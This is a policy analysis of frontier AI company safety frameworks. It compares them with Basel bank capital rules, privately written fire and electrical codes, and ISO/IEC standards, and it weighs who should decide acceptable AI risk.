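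Outsiders use pausing as a benchmark more than companies do. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed readiness to pause among the practices it wanted from developers, and Florida has since used OpenAI's pause to argue for a court order. But Anthropic has loosened its own commitment to pause, and OpenAI decides when its pauses end. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites the researcher Jonas Schuett's explanation that pausing is so expensive that companies have strong incentives to comply only superficially.

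*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) concludes that companies are moving from voluntary commitments towards specific requirements for development, testing and release. That may be true within each company, but the requirements become an industry standard only if companies adopt similar ones.

### How demanding would a standard based on current practice be?

Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest how much a regulator could gain by turning companies' existing promises into rules. The researchers, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored every framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if it did not mention the subject to 100% if it fully met the criterion. They gave more credit for firm promises than for optional ones. They weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

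A standard based on the median framework would score 18%, and one based on the best single framework, Anthropic's, would score 34%. Combining the best practice of all twelve companies would raise the score to 54%.

Suppose Company A scores 80% on testing, 10% on outside audits and 0% on spotting new kinds of risk, while Company B scores 20%, 60% and 0%. With equal weights, A averages 30% and B 27%. A company that copied A's testing and B's audits would have a combined score of 47%, but it would have nothing to copy on new risks.

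The real frameworks have similar gaps. No company scored above 10% on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and none reached 25% on stating how much risk it accepts in terms outsiders can verify. All twelve scored zero on letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic has since given up any veto over METR's findings, so a company's practice can improve before its framework does. But a standard copied from the 2025 texts would have omitted that protection.

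| Area | Median | Best practice of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

A legislature could set a fairly demanding governance standard using promises that at least one company has already made. G42, for example, commits to annual external audits of its compliance. Even the best existing promises on risk analysis are weak, possibly because nobody has yet developed good methods, so a legislature would have to look beyond the industry or pay for research to set a demanding standard there.

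SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use "industry-consensus best practices". A practice that only one company follows is not a consensus, so the phrase probably means something closer to the 18% than the 54%. The EU Code's term, "state-of-the-art", could set a higher standard.

These percentages measure how close the frameworks come to an ideal that the researchers deliberately set high, and a framework that scores 54% would not necessarily make a model 54% safe. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Companies outside the five leading developers earned 16 of the 65 top scores, and they may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out.

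### Banks that measured their own risk

Bank regulators have already tried relying on banks to measure their own risk. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses when borrowers default. Under the 1988 Basel accord, which a committee of central banks and regulators drafted, a $100 million loan to a company normally required $8 million of capital, whether the company was sound or struggling.

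Basel II, which the Basel Committee published in 2004, let a bank use its own model to estimate a borrower's chance of default, if its regulator approved the model. The committee's formula then converted the estimate into a capital requirement. For a typical $100 million corporate loan, the bank needed about $7.4 million of capital if it estimated a 1% chance of default within a year, and about $5.6 million if it estimated 0.5%. A bank could therefore free about $1.8 million by halving its estimate, even if the borrower was no safer.

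*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that borrowers from German banks defaulted more often than the banks' models had predicted. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked banks to assess the same hypothetical loans, and their answers differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios by up to two percentage points from a benchmark of 10%.

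The committee responded in 2017 by barring banks from using their own models for some assets and limiting how far the models could reduce capital elsewhere. A bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its capital requirement, must be at least 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If all a bank's loans were like the $100 million loan and the standard method required $8 million for each, the minimum would be $5.8 million per loan, whatever the bank's model predicted.

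AI companies face a similar temptation when they rate their own models. The Basel reform suggests keeping the company's own assessment but adding a minimum that the assessment cannot reduce.

California's approach looks more permissive than Basel II. Bank regulators wrote the formula and approved the models, whereas SB 53 gives officials neither role. Bank regulators could also compare predictions with thousands of actual defaults. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and a company's first serious error might cause one. A regulator also can't copy the 72.5% minimum, because AI safeguards have no common unit like a dollar of capital.

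Basel II is also weaker evidence against self-assessment than its reputation suggests. The largest American banks had not yet switched to it when the 2008 financial crisis began, so the new rules cannot explain their failures.

### Private safety codes that became law

Fire and electrical codes are a more encouraging example. Insurers, electrical companies and architects drew up the first US National Electrical Code in 1897, and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private non-profit, now revises it every three years. States and cities across the country have adopted it as law, often with changes, and their inspectors enforce it.

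The NFPA technical committees that write the code include manufacturers, electricians, insurers, testing laboratories and government inspectors, and no single interest may hold more than a third of the votes. Anyone can propose a change. Insurers are especially useful members because they pay for fire damage and so have a financial reason to want strict rules.

Industry has still tried to capture the process. In 1980 a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, threatened steel conduit makers. They recruited 230 people to join the NFPA and vote against it at the annual meeting, where it lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the steel companies were not immune from liability under competition law. A court could intervene because there were agreed rules for writing the code and a rival had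 lost business.

The public consents to a code through the vote to adopt it, and that vote can be a real choice. When a private model code for houses began requiring fire sprinklers in new homes, most states removed the requirement, while California and Maryland kept it. But citizens have sometimes had trouble reading the law that binds them, because private organisations claim copyright in their codes. The NFPA and other organisations sued a non-profit for posting such codes online. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the non-profit could post standards that governments had made law.

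AI frameworks differ from these codes in who writes and adopts them. Each company writes its own framework, with no guaranteed role for insurers, inspectors or likely victims. A state that adopts the electrical code usually chooses a particular edition and can reject the next one, but under SB 53 California can't reject a company's revision of its framework.

The physical risks are also easier to understand than those of AI. Fires happen every day, laboratories can burn test walls, and an inspector can look at the wiring before a builder closes the wall. Nobody can inspect a model's intentions in the same way, so even a well-balanced committee on AI standards would have less evidence to work with than the NFPA does.

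### The formal standards bodies

AI has standards bodies that resemble the NFPA. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international standards by consensus, CEN and CENELEC do the same for Europe, and NIST publishes guidance in the United States. Other dangerous industries have detailed rules from such bodies or from governments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites ISO 26262 for cars and a British regulation that requires offshore operators to produce a safety case, a structured argument that an installation is safe. According to the paper, frontier AI lacks relevant standards.

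*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a research memo from Oxford, compares five companies' frameworks with ISO and IEC risk management standards and finds the standards more systematic. A company that follows the standards has to justify the limits it sets, translate test results into the likelihood and severity of harm, and check whether its safeguards work. The frameworks often leave these steps out.

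Aviation has an example of a justified limit. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, the industry limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. If a type of aircraft flew 30 million hours a year in total, this limit would allow about one such failure every 33 years. An AI company's "High" rating has no comparable meaning, and it is unclear whether "High" represents the same risk in biology as in cybersecurity.

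The standards, by contrast, are abstract, mostly predate general-purpose AI and change slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, far less often than Anthropic revises its policy. The frameworks also contain practical measures that AI risk standards rarely mention, such as screening for misuse, releasing a model in stages, and using quick tests to decide when a model needs deeper ones. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the standards and the frameworks. Several contributors worked at SaferAI, and one of them also worked on the scoring study, so the two critiques of company frameworks are not fully independent.

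Standards bodies have only begun to draw on company frameworks. The most direct attempt is INCITS 594, a planned US standard for managing the risks of frontier AI. ANSI, which accredits US standards developers, invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to join the work in June (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026)). Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, publicly backed the project. The Forum's members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and supporting standards is one of its main tasks, so company frameworks will probably supply much of the material. In September 2025, the Forum also drew on its members' expertise to send NIST comments on a planned standard for testing AI (*FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025)). It is too early to tell whether either standard will adopt a company's thresholds.

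European standards have less to do with company frameworks. The European Commission asked for standards on "high-risk" AI systems, a category that covers uses such as hiring and is separate from the Act's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, *Standard Setting* (2023)). The work has been so slow that CEN and CENELEC took what they called an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed it up (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). A standard on quality management took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The one on risk management was still a draft in May (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management* (2026)). For frontier models, the EU Code fills the role that a formal standard might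 otherwise have.

According to NIST's *ISO/IEC 25870*, ISO and IEC are also preparing a standard on reporting AI incidents, but are basing it on a framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Company frameworks are therefore one of several sources for standards.

US legislators rely on different sources for different kinds of AI. Fryc argues that NIST's framework and ISO's standard for managing AI are becoming "de facto legal requirements". A Washington State bill would presume that a company following either one complies with the bill's rules on automated decisions. Frontier AI bills generally name neither and refer instead to "industry-consensus best practices". Company practice therefore has the most influence over the most capable models, for which formal standards are least developed.

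### Who should decide how safe is safe enough?

Defenders of company-made rules first cite developers' expertise. Developers see their models before anyone else does and have the staff and computing power to test them. Critics can accept this and still object that knowing what a model can do doesn't determine how much danger other people should have to bear. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, partly agrees, writing in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that determining acceptable trade-offs "requires inclusive public discourse".

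Private governance lets companies correct poor rules quickly, as its defenders also argue, but it lets them weaken good ones just as quickly. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI promised in February 2025 to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August said only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, then removed the number. The researchers found no clear justification for either company's changes, although they credited Anthropic with explaining version 3.0 at length.

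Defenders also point out that companies have tried their rules on real products, which shows that companies can follow them. Critics will answer that this doesn't show the rules prevent disasters, which have been too rare to provide a test. Some companies have also failed to follow their rules. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having promised to share its test results.

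Critics fear capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, repeats a saying that "standards are made by those in the room", and the largest developers can afford to send people to every meeting. Formal committees can be captured too, as the steel conduit makers showed. Defenders of private governance can add that separate company frameworks offer some protection, because a careless company cannot vote down a careful rival's policy. But the careless company can still ignore that policy, so separate frameworks preserve the better rule but do not make other companies adopt it.

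Critics also complain that the public never agreed to the companies' thresholds. Defenders can reply that elected legislators in California, New York and Illinois chose to rely on company frameworks and can change their minds. That is a good defense of the duty to publish and follow a framework, but a weaker defense of the thresholds, which those legislators never voted on. Formal bodies face a similar problem. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates a group limited to the countries that signed a 2024 declaration in Seoul as high in expertise and responsiveness but low in legitimacy, yet still suggests safety thresholds as a suitable subject for that group.

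The critics' strongest objection is that companies set the standards they must meet. Defenders answer that a published standard is easier to criticise and raise than a secret one, and that the EU's AI Office, or a court following *The T.J. Hooper*, can still find it too low. These checks help, but a lawsuit usually comes after the harm. For an irreversible catastrophe, a public authority would need to set the acceptable level of risk before release, using the companies' tests as evidence.
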